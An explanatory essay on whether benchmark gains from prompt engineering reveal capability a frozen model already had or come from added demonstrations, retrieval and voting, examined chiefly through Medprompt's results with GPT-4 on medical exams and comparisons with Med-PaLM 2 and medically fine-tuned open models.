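# Do large benchmark gains from prompt engineering reveal capability a model already had?

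## What a prompt can change, and the two readings of a gain

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) until the network predicts the next word or word fragment well. The weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further, so a user who wants different behaviour has to change the input, called the prompt. Prompt engineering is the practice of revising the prompt to get better output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, likewise defines it as changing the input without changing the parameters.

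A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and revising the prompt can raise a model's score substantially. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) got GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to outscore medically fine-tuned models on medical exam questions without training it further. Programs can now search for good prompts automatically. Such a gain has two possible explanations. The model may have been able to answer the questions all along, but the plain prompt failed to bring the answers out. Or the new prompt, with the data and software behind it, may have supplied something the model lacked.

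### Frozen models, prompts and demonstrations

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights do not change while people try prompts on it. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, meaning examples with correct answers attached. A model fine-tuned on data from one field, such as medicine, is a specialist model, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 are generalists.

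*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists the common components of a prompt: an instruction, examples of the task done correctly, directions about format and style, a role for the model to play, and any additional information the task needs. For a benchmark, the experimenter writes a template with an empty slot for each question in turn. A small program, the extractor, then picks the final answer out of the model's output, reducing "This phrase is positive" to "positive". The survey describes prompt engineering as a loop in which the experimenter runs the template over a dataset, scores the answers, changes the template, and runs it again. The baseline prompt is the plain prompt against which the experimenter measures any improvement.

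A demonstration is a worked example inside the prompt. For translation, a prompt might contain several English sentences, each with its French version, followed by an English sentence for the model to translate. Prompts are called few-shot if they contain several demonstrations and zero-shot if they contain none. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations and found that they often helped. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They called the effect in-context learning. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" is misleading, since the skill may already have been in the training data and the examples may only specify the task.

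Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Demonstrations that include reasoning will elicit it, and often the instruction "let's think step by step" is enough. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) suggests why it should help. If the format forces the model to give its answer in the first token of its reply, the model has only one pass through the network to work it out. If it writes out steps first, each new pass can use the text that earlier passes produced.

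An ensemble combines several runs on the same question into one answer, usually by majority vote. Suppose a model gets a certain yes-or-no question right in 60% of runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of five runs will then be right about 68% of the time. If single runs are right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to about 32%. Voting therefore strengthens whatever tendency the model already has on a question. It also requires more calls to the model. Nori and colleagues note that the medical model Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44 for one question. The software that makes these calls and counts the votes is part of the harness, the machinery around a model that manages its context, tools and runs.

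### How a gain is measured

Researchers usually divide a benchmark into training, validation and test parts. In ordinary machine learning, they fit the weights on the training part, choose among versions of the system on the validation part, and then measure the chosen version once on the test part. With a frozen model there are no weights to fit, but researchers can still take demonstrations from the training part and compare candidate prompts on the validation part.

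Holding back part of a benchmark for a final test is useful even though a prompt changes nothing in the model, because choosing a prompt is a way of fitting the benchmark. Suppose an experimenter tries forty prompts on the same 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score will still vary by about four points through luck, and the best of the forty will probably look a few points better than it is. Nori and colleagues therefore treat the prompting strategy as a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses rather than one learned in training. They also warn that a prompt containing the benchmark's own questions and answers works as a lookup table and will do far better on those questions than on new ones. They hid 20% of each dataset until the final test. This guards against lucky scores and copied answers, but it doesn't show whether a gain that survives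 the test came from the model or from the prompt.

There are two common ways to state the size of a gain. Percentage points are the new score minus the old. Relative error reduction is the share of the old mistakes that have gone:

relative error reduction = (new − old) / (100 − old)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 10 points, and it halves the errors from 20 per hundred questions to 10. The two measures can rank gains differently, as these invented cases show.

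| Old score | New score | Gain in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 96 | 98 | 2 | 50% |

Near the top of the scale, a small gain in points is a large percentage reduction in errors, so it helps to check whether a headline reports the gain in points or the reduction in errors, and which system the earlier score came from. Nori and colleagues correctly report a 27% reduction in errors for a rise from 86.5 to 90.2 (3.7 divided by 13.5). But the 86.5 was a specialist model's score, so the 27% compares two different systems and does not measure how much prompting improved GPT-4.

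The formula also assumes that a score of 100 is attainable. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96. A model that starts at 80 then has 16 points of headroom (the distance between the baseline score and the best attainable score), and a rise to 90 covers 10 of those 16 points.

### Two readings

On the elicitation reading, a prompt gain shows capability the model already had, because changing the prompt does not change the weights. If a prompt contains no medical facts and the model now answers more medical questions correctly, the facts must have come from the weights. The baseline score was lower because the baseline prompt left the task ambiguous, required an answer before any reasoning, or led to replies in a form the extractor could not read. People who produce such gains tend to describe them this way. Nori and colleagues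 write that prompting can "unlock deeper specialist capabilities", and Microsoft's announcement of their work, *The Power of Prompting*, describes prompts as "evoking" expertise. Holtzman and Tan (2025) make the general case in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They regard prompting as a behavioural science of trained systems, and claim that nearly every major capability people attribute to language models, including few-shot learning and chain of thought, was first discovered through prompting.

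On the engineering reading, the gain came from the content, data or machinery supplied with the prompt, and the higher score belongs to a whole system that includes the frozen model. A long prompt can carry facts, rules and solved cases that the model would otherwise have got wrong. A search over many prompts can also pass information from the labelled examples into the wording of the winning prompt, even if none of the examples appear in it. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes specifying a task, which tells the model what to do and how to approach it, from supplying context, which gives it the knowledge and evidence it needs. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, call supplying context "knowledge injection". Their example is a physician who gives a model the current evidence on a treatment and asks for an explanation that patients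 can follow. They are writing about responsible use, not benchmarks, but a higher benchmark score obtained this way would likewise not show that the model already knew the evidence.

The content of a prompt gives a rough first test of which reading is right. Germani and Spitale observe that telling a model to "act as a cardiologist" may change its answers but does not give it expertise it lacks. That instruction contains no cardiology, so if it reliably raised a cardiology score on new questions, the elicitation reading would be much better supported. If a page of treatment guidelines raised the same score, that would favour the engineering reading, at least for the questions the guidelines cover.

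Other evidence fits both readings. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that a good prompt for GPT-4o may not be a good one for its successor, GPT-5. We would expect this if a prompt is a component built to fit one model, but also if different models misread different instructions. Holtzman and Tan do not defend every tuned prompt. They reserve the name "prompt science" for experiments that make falsifiable claims about how inputs affect a model, and distinguish it from the search for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, which is often done by brute force and produces many of the largest benchmark gains.

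### Demonstrations as task location

Reynolds and McDonell gave an early statement of the elicitation reading for demonstrations, where it is least obvious because a solved example looks like teaching. They argued that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task" from the examples, and that the main function of few-shot prompting is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". If so, a prompt with no examples should do as well, provided it identifies the task clearly enough.

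They tested this on French-to-English translation, scoring the output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the larger of the two GPT-3 models they tested, the zero-shot prompt from OpenAI's original evaluation scored 18.7, and the version with ten demonstrations scored 27.9. Their own zero-shot prompt, little more than the names of the two languages with a colon after each, scored 33.3. Adding one demonstration lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. With ten demonstrations, the score was 33.4. They also found that in many of the failures under OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model had continued in French or printed blanks, as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. They concluded that earlier zero-shot scores had "significantly underestimated" GPT-3.

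Budget and time limited the experiment to a single illustrative task. On the smaller model, the colon prompt scored slightly below ten demonstrations (23.5 against 25.1), though a prompt announcing a masterful French translator scored above them, at 26.5. The experiment also could not include a rerun of OpenAI's prompt with 64 demonstrations, and OpenAI's published score for that prompt, 38.3 on the larger model, is higher than any the experiment obtained. The result therefore supports the paper's hedged wording, but not a claim that demonstrations never teach a model anything.

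Translation is also a favorable example for the argument. Nobody learns French from ten sentences, so the French had to be in the weights already. Brown and colleagues had made the same observation a year earlier, but they left the general question open. They described a spectrum from recognizing a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch while reading the prompt, and suspected that GPT-3's place on it varied from task to task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, while unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after reading its definition, seemed much more likely to be learned from the prompt. The made-up word is the clearest case, since the model could have found its definition only in the prompt.

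### Why the answer matters

If a gain was elicited, the earlier low score understated what the model could do, and every decision based on that score relied on an underestimate. A laboratory that tests a model for a dangerous skill with a plain prompt may find little because of the prompt, and someone with a better prompt can later elicit the skill from the same weights. If the gain was engineered, the low score was a fair measure of the model alone, and the high score measures the model combined with demonstrations, labelled data and repeated runs. Anyone who wants the high score has to provide the same additions, and it is unfair to compare that score with the score of a rival model tested without them.

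A single gain can include both capability the model already had and information the prompt supplied. For example, a model might score 60 on 100 questions, with 12 of its 40 failures being right answers in a form the extractor could not read. Adding a line about format raises the score to 72. Then adding a page of drug-dosage rules that the model did not otherwise have raises it to 80. The full gain of 20 points halves the errors, but the original score understated the model's existing capability by only 12 points.

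Voting doesn't fit either description well. The five-run majority vote that raised accuracy from 60% to 68% added no facts or instructions, and the right answer was already the model's most frequent one. But a single run is still right only 60% of the time, and the gain requires something outside the model to run it repeatedly and count the answers.

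## How Medprompt took GPT-4 past medically fine-tuned models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, Nori, King and colleagues tested it on medical exams in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Their very plain prompt had a line announcing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by the question, the options and a space for the answer. On MedQA, a benchmark whose questions imitate the United States Medical Licensing Examination, GPT-4 answered 78.9% of questions correctly with no demonstrations and 81.4% with five chosen at random.

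GPT-4 had to answer in a single token, and a setting in OpenAI's interface made the letters of the available options more likely. There was therefore almost no chance of misreading an answer, so later gains on MedQA can't be explained by correct answers that the scoring missed. But the single-token limit also left GPT-4 no room to reason before it answered.

The group tried two simple changes to the prompt, and neither helped much. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before answering did not raise its score on an official sample exam. Demonstrations that a panel of clinicians had picked for an earlier Google model did slightly better than random ones on MedQA (82.3% against 81.4%) and slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

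In November 2023, several of the same researchers published Medprompt, which combines retrieved demonstrations, chain of thought and an ensemble. With it, Nori and colleagues got GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, the first score above 90% on that benchmark. Google's specialist model, Med-PaLM 2, had the best earlier score, 86.5%.

### One exam question, step by step

Medprompt runs a preparation stage once over the training questions and an answering stage for each test question. Nori and colleagues illustrate the preparation with a training question about a 22-year-old marathon runner whose right ribs hurt during long runs. His heart and lungs are normal, but his fourth and fifth ribs don't move properly when he breathes out. Which muscle would be most useful in correcting this: the anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor or quadratus lumborum?

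The program sends GPT-4 the question and the options, with a template that asks for an explanation followed by a letter. GPT-4 wrote that the main muscle involved, the internal intercostal, was not among the options. It correctly chose the pectoralis minor, reasoning that this muscle starts from the third to fifth ribs and could help by pulling them down during exhalation. If the letter matches the answer key, the program stores the question in a pool with GPT-4's reasoning and answer.

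If GPT-4 had answered latissimus dorsi, the program would have discarded that attempt, on the assumption that reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can't be trusted. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the filter still lets through some bad reasoning, since with four options GPT-4 will sometimes reason badly and pick the right letter anyway. The program also has GPT-4 attempt each training question several times with the options in different orders, and keeps only the correct attempts. A question that GPT-4 usually gets wrong can therefore enter the pool if GPT-4 gets it right once.

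The paper is inconsistent about what GPT-4 saw at this stage. Two passages say it wrote its explanation from the question and the correct answer. The detailed account and the published algorithm have GPT-4 work out its own answer, with the answer key used only afterwards as a filter. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up mainly about a later OpenAI model that scored 96.0% on MedQA from a plain prompt, also describes a filter. That account is therefore more likely. The difference matters for the elicitation reading because a model that has seen the answer can build an argument towards it, and the stored reasoning would then contain information from the key. With a filter, GPT-4 reached every stored answer by itself, and the key only determined which attempts were kept.

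The program also computes an embedding of each training question, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A separate, lightweight OpenAI model called text-embedding-ada-002 does this, and it gives similar lists to texts about similar things. Now suppose that the test contains a question about a rower with a stiff rib (an invented case). The program embeds the new question and measures its distance from every question in the pool:

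distance(q, Q) = 1 − (v_q · v_Q) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_Q‖)

Here v_q and v_Q are the embeddings of the stored question and the test question. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens. The program takes the five nearest questions, probably including the marathon runner's, and puts them into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and answers. The rower's question goes at the end, and GPT-4 follows the pattern of the examples, writing out its reasoning and then a letter.

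The program does this five times with the same demonstrations, but shuffles the answer options for the rower question before each run. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, and GPT-4 has a mild form of this bias. If it leans towards option C when unsure, a fixed order would push all five runs towards the same muscle, even if that muscle is wrong. Shuffling tends to put different muscles at C, so the bias spreads votes across them, while any real preference for one muscle still adds to that muscle's total. Medprompt's answer is the muscle with the most votes, whichever letters it had.

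### Scores on nine datasets

Nori and colleagues tested the method on nine multiple-choice datasets from the MultiMedQA collection. MedQA had 1,273 test questions. MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, had 4,183, and PubMedQA had 500 that GPT-4 had to answer from the abstracts of research papers. The other six were medically relevant subjects from MMLU, a general benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

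| Dataset | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| College medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

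The plain-prompt column shows the better of GPT-4's zero-shot and five-shot scores from March, so the baseline is not artificially low. The paper's claim that GPT-4 with Medprompt outperforms the other models on every benchmark is slightly too strong, because it ties on professional medicine and leads on PubMedQA by only 0.2 points, or one question out of 500. On most of the other datasets, it leads by several points. On MedQA, it made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, with about 125 wrong answers compared with about 172.

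The improvement over GPT-4's own baseline is harder to measure. Nori and colleagues report 9 points, from 81.4 to 90.2. But according to the 2024 follow-up, Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 version, while the 81.4 came from the first release of GPT-4, so some of the gain may come from a better model. The original paper's breakdown of the gain starts from a zero-shot score of 81.7, 2.8 points above the zero-shot score from March. If the 81.7 comes from a fresh run on the newer model, as seems likely, the weights stayed the same throughout the breakdown, and prompting accounts for 8.5 points.

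Nori and colleagues hid a random 20% of each dataset until the end and saw no sign of overfitting when they tested on it. Averaged over the nine datasets, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the unseen ones, and it did better on the unseen questions in six of the nine.

The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, since the unseen fifth of MedQA is about 255 questions, and a score near 90% on that many has a standard error of nearly two points. Still, a method that depended on quirks of the development questions should have scored lower on the unseen ones, and Medprompt didn't. Medprompt also left little room for overfitting, because it has only a handful of settings, such as five demonstrations and five runs, and no hand-written medical text that could have been tuned to particular questions. When Nori and colleagues used 20 demonstrations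 and 11 runs, the MedQA score rose only to 90.6%.

### Exams outside medicine

Nothing in the procedure refers to medicine, so Nori and colleagues ran it on eight more datasets. Six were MMLU subjects: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The other two were practice questions for the American nursing licence, which are medical but were not in the collection the group had used to develop the method. Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores on the eight by an average of 7.3 points over the zero-shot baseline, compared with 7.1 points on the nine medical datasets.

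Accounting and philosophy gained about as much as medicine, which rules out the idea that the developers had built medical knowledge into the method. The similarity also makes it less apt to describe the gains as specialist skill, since medicine should have gained more than philosophy if Medprompt had drawn out medical expertise in particular. The gains look more like the effect of something general, such as time to reason and a vote over several attempts, which would help on any multiple-choice exam whose material GPT-4 partly knows. The knowledge of medicine, law or accounting itself probably comes from the weights, but each test also supplied solved questions from its own field.

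The full MMLU benchmark was harder. According to *promptbase*, Microsoft's published collection of scripts for the method, the original Medprompt scored 89.1% across all 57 subjects, and using 20 runs per question instead of five raised that to 89.56%. After looking at the subjects where it did relatively badly, the developers suspected that chain of thought hurt performance on simple factual questions. They added ten prompts that ask for an answer directly, and had GPT-4 judge whether each question needed a scratch pad. Runs with reasoning counted double in the vote if it did, and half if it didn't. This version, Medprompt+, gained about another half point, reaching 90.10% in a table published by Microsoft, against 90.04% for Google's Gemini Ultra.

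Medprompt+ fits the engineering reading better than the original Medprompt does. Its developers added the extra parts in response to weak results on the benchmark they were trying to win. In the medical study, the unseen 20% was meant to catch this kind of adjustment. The additions put Medprompt+ 0.06 percentage points ahead of Gemini Ultra.

### What each component added

An ablation measures what the parts of a system contribute by removing them, or by adding them one at a time. Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's parts in order of complexity and measured accuracy on MedQA after each addition. The scores below come from the diagram in Microsoft's announcement.

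| Configuration | MedQA accuracy | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 81.7 | |
| Random demonstrations added | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| Self-written chain of thought added | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| Most similar demonstrations instead of random ones | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| Five shuffled runs and a vote | 90.2 | +1.8 |

According to the paper's text, the vote added 2.2 points, which would leave about 0.7 for the switch to similar demonstrations. These shares are approximate in any case because, as Nori and colleagues warn, they depend on the order in which the parts are added.

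Random demonstrations are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 the medicine it needed. Medical licensing questions cover all of medicine, and five chosen at random will rarely contain the fact needed to answer the next one. They probably made the task clearer, as Reynolds and McDonell argued for translation. The comparison with the clinicians' demonstrations in March supports this, since expert selection made almost no difference. This step favours the elicitation reading, although the demonstrations had to come from a labelled dataset.

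Chain of thought contributed the most, and it mattered who wrote the reasoning. In a side experiment, Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 five fixed demonstrations, without voting, and varied only the source of the reasoning. GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA with reasoning it had written itself, compared with 83.8% with the reasoning clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. The expert reasoning did no better than random demonstrations without any reasoning, with which GPT-4 scored 83.9% in the main ablation.

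If the demonstrations worked by supplying medical knowledge, the experts' reasoning should have worked at least as well as GPT-4's, but it scored three points lower. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations may better suit its own strengths and limitations, or that the experts' explanations contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. The length of the demonstrations may also explain the gap. For the marathon runner question, the expert wrote little more than that the pectoralis minor is the only option attached to the third to fifth ribs, while GPT-4 wrote a paragraph. A model that imitates longer demonstrations will write longer reasoning, and so do more computation before choosing an answer. The 2024 follow-up mentions an experiment by other researchers in which even meaningless intermediate tokens improved a model's answers. Whichever explanation is right, the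 medical facts in GPT-4's reasoning still came from its weights.

The answer key contributed to this step through the filter, and the ablation has no run without the filter. If GPT-4 got 85% of the training questions right, 15% of the unfiltered demonstrations would end in a wrong answer. If those were spread evenly, roughly 56% of prompts with five demonstrations would contain at least one. It is unclear from these results whether that would have lowered GPT-4's score by a few tenths of a point or by most of the 3.4 points.

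The ablation also leaves out the most useful comparison for the elicitation reading, a prompt that asks for reasoning but contains no demonstrations. That would have shown how much GPT-4 gains from reasoning without labelled data. The closest result is the one from March, where the bare instruction to think step by step produced no gain. That test used an earlier version of GPT-4 and a different, smaller exam, so it isn't conclusive, but it does count against the simplest explanation, that GPT-4 needed only to be told to reason. It may have needed demonstrations to show it what sort of reasoning to write.

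Retrieval is the step most likely to have added knowledge. A training question similar to the test question may depend on the same fact, and its stored solution would then put that fact into the prompt. The 2024 follow-up classifies this part of Medprompt as retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant material in an outside source and adding it to the prompt. Yet retrieval raised the score the least. A gain of 1.1 points on 1,273 questions is about 14 more correct answers, and 0.7 points is about nine. Even if all of those answers depended on facts from similar questions, retrieval would explain at most about an eighth of the 8.5-point gain. The filter also limits how much new knowledge these questions could add, since it kept only those GPT-4 had already answered correctly at least once.

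The final vote recovered correct answers that GPT-4 was already giving in a good share of its runs, and shuffling the answer choices cancelled some of its preference for particular positions. A majority vote doesn't make single runs more accurate, so reaching 90.2% requires five runs per question.

### What came from outside the weights

Nori and colleagues firmly support the elicitation reading, writing that GPT-4 "possesses deep specialist capabilities that can be evoked via prompt innovation" and that their techniques "make no specific use of domain expertise". But Medprompt also needed a few things that GPT-4's weights did not contain.

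Medprompt relies on several resources outside GPT-4. The largest is a set of labelled training questions, which Medprompt uses as demonstrations and whose answers it uses to decide which of GPT-4's explanations to keep. A separate neural network, the embedding model, chooses the demonstrations. Medprompt also calls GPT-4 at least once for every training question during preparation, and five times for every test question, where the plain prompt needed one call. The harness shuffles the answer options and keeps track of which letter stood for which answer. These additions don't change GPT-4, but a user who typed the same exam question into a chat window wouldn't have them.

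The claim about domain expertise holds for Medprompt's method, but less so for its inputs. No doctor wrote or selected anything specifically for Medprompt, and the same code ran on law and accounting questions. But people who knew medicine wrote the training questions and the answer key. Nori and colleagues call the training set an inexpensive source of demonstrations, but it is inexpensive only if someone else has already paid to create it. In a field with no bank of solved questions, Medprompt would have no examples to retrieve and no answers to check its explanations against, so someone would have to bring in experts.

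These additions would most weaken the elicitation reading if the solved questions supplied medical knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. One later result suggests that solved questions can't supply the missing knowledge alone. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, rebuilt the main parts of Medprompt on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. On MedQA, chain of thought with no demonstrations scored highest, at 64.03%, ahead of every version with demonstrations or retrieval. A small model has more gaps in its medical knowledge than GPT-4, so if the solved questions filled gaps, it should have benefited more. Alternatively, the small model may handle long prompts badly and have been unable to use the information in them. Either way, the gain depends heavily on the model that receives the prompt.

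The March study provides better evidence that GPT-4 had untapped knowledge. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4-base, the version from before OpenAI trained the model on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. With the same plain prompts, the base model scored 84.5% on MedQA with no demonstrations and 86.1% with five, compared with 78.9% and 81.4% for the released version. Its five-demonstration score was within half a point of Med-PaLM 2's, even though the base model was not specialized for medicine and answered in one token, with no reasoning or voting.

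The later training is very unlikely to have been meant to remove medical facts. It seems more likely that it made GPT-4 less ready to produce them in answer to a bare multiple-choice question, and that Medprompt recovered some of them. This would fit the elicitation reading well, but it remains an inference because the base model and the further-trained model have different weights, and the extra training may have permanently damaged some knowledge. A question-by-question comparison would help. If Medprompt's gains were mostly on questions the base model had answered correctly, it would be hard to argue that the prompt supplied the answers.

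Medprompt might also have improved GPT-4's recall of MedQA answers instead of its medical reasoning. GPT-4's training data included much of the public internet, which may have contained MedQA questions with their answers. In that case, the prompt would still have elicited something the model already had, but the gain would be little evidence of medical ability. In March, Nori and colleagues had tested for memorization by giving GPT-4 part of a question and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. It reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, almost word for word 17% of the time. On official licensing-exam materials, which are behind a paywall, it never reached 50% overlap. As they point out, this method is good at confirming memorization but poor at ruling it out. Paywalled exams are also less likely than public datasets like MedQA to have been in the training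 data.

An exam written after the model's release is a stronger check, because the model cannot have been recalling the answers. In the follow-up, Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 275 questions, in the original Japanese, from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, three months after the model's release. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five demonstrations and 92.7% with Medprompt. That is about 15 more correct answers and 43% fewer errors, close to the 47% reduction in errors that Medprompt achieved over five-shot prompting on MedQA. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few questions.

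## Whether prompted generalists and specialists were compared on equal terms

GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with Med-PaLM 2's best score of 86.5%. The claim that a generalist matched a specialist here could mean three things. It could mean that one complete system, with its prompts and repeated runs, answered more exam questions correctly than the other, that fine-tuning on medical data adds little to a model that already has a good prompt, or that GPT-4's weights hold as much medical knowledge as Med-PaLM 2's.

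To compare two systems, researchers only need to run both on the same questions. To find out what fine-tuning adds, they have to compare a model before and after tuning, using equally good prompts for both versions. Knowledge is the hardest to compare, because nobody can simply list the facts in a model's weights, and every score also depends on how well the prompt brings them out.

Medprompt's results compare GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2. The two systems differed in base model, training and prompts, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

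### Med-PaLM 2's own prompting

Google built Med-PaLM 2 on PaLM 2, its general-purpose model at the time. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) report fine-tuning it on 182,822 training questions from MedMCQA, 10,178 from MedQA and 64 examples of consumer health questions. Medprompt also used MedQA's training questions, but it retrieved some of them as demonstrations instead of training on them. The paper's main tables compare Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and an older Google model, but not with PaLM 2 before the medical tuning, so they don't show how much the tuning contributed.

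Med-PaLM 2 also had elaborate prompts. In Google's most compute-intensive method, ensemble refinement, the model first answers a question 11 times, writing out its reasoning each time, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. It then receives the question and all 11 attempts, and writes an improved explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Each question therefore takes 44 model calls, compared with five for Medprompt once its preparation is done.

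The published MedQA scores allow a rough comparison at three levels of prompting.

| Prompting on MedQA | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations without reasoning | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning by experts | 83.7 (vote over 11 runs) | 83.8 (one run) |
| Each team's full method | 85.4 (44 runs) | 90.2 (5 runs) |

With five plain demonstrations, GPT-4 was 1.7 points ahead of Med-PaLM 2. That is about 22 questions out of 1,273, which could easily be chance. With the experts' reasoning, a single run of GPT-4 did as well as a vote over 11 runs of Med-PaLM 2, although that run probably used a newer version of GPT-4. A clear gap opened only with the full methods.

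Prompting also raised the score of the specialist, Med-PaLM 2, by 5.7 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-4. Medprompt might have helped Med-PaLM 2 more than ensemble refinement did, but Nori and colleagues didn't run it on that model, which is closed. They did try Google's expert-written demonstrations on GPT-4.

Another difference in method favoured Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues point out that its published scores are the best of several prompting methods, chosen separately for each dataset, while GPT-4 used Medprompt on all of them. Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% on MedQA came from a separate version that Google had fine-tuned on MedQA alone. On the professional medicine questions, where the two systems tied at 95.2%, Med-PaLM 2 reached that score with five plain demonstrations and scored only 92.3% with ensemble refinement. If Google had used ensemble refinement on every dataset, GPT-4 with Medprompt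 would have led on all nine, by 2.1 to 7.1 points.

The claim about systems is therefore sound for multiple-choice exams, but it doesn't extend to writing full answers to patients' questions, which Google also tuned Med-PaLM 2 to do. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on the multiple-choice part of the collection. Singhal and colleagues had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians, and the evaluators preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria.

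GPT-4 nearly tied the specialist when prompted with plain demonstrations, which suggests that it could already use about as much of the medical knowledge the exams test. The result is much weaker evidence about the value of fine-tuning. GPT-4 may have been a better model to start from, in which case the same medical training might have improved it too. Nori and colleagues write that fine-tuning and prompting could complement each other.

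### Medical models and their own base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made the comparison needed to test the claim about fine-tuning. They compared seven openly available medical language models with the general models they were built from. Each pair has the same architecture and size, and differs only in the extra medical training. For most of the medical models, this training was further text prediction on PubMed articles, clinical guidelines and similar material.

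The group chose prompts for each model separately. They combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three demonstrations, scored all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions, and kept the best. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the group used it and searched only over the demonstrations. They then tested both models on 13 question sets: MedQA with four options and with five, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and nine medical subjects from MMLU.

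To allow for luck, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. A medical model won on a dataset if the resulting 95% interval lay entirely above zero, lost if it lay entirely below, and otherwise tied. With three demonstrations, the numbers of datasets won, tied and lost were as follows.

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
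|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Clinical-Camel has two fewer datasets because its developers had trained it on part of MedQA. Averaged over the seven models, the medical version won in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without demonstrations, and its scores were low in absolute terms. Two medical models that also accept images had one win, 13 ties and two losses between them on eight sets of questions about scans, slides and similar pictures.

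The losses probably exaggerate the harm done by medical training. Jeong and colleagues scored each model's written answer, so a model that rambled or repeated the options got no credit. When they restricted the output to the answer letters, losses fell to 14.7% and ties rose to 74.1%, while wins stayed near 11%. Many of the medical models seem to have become worse at answering in the required form without losing much medical knowledge.

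Choosing prompts separately for each model had a large effect on the results. Clinical-Camel beat Llama-2-70B on none of the 11 datasets when each model had its own best prompt. When Llama-2-70B had to use the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, the medical model won on six and lost on none. Apart from the demonstrations, the two models' preferred formats for one MMLU subject differ only in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Across all seven medical models, tested without demonstrations, the average win rate was 9.4% under the fair procedure. It rose to 70.5% when the group tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win.

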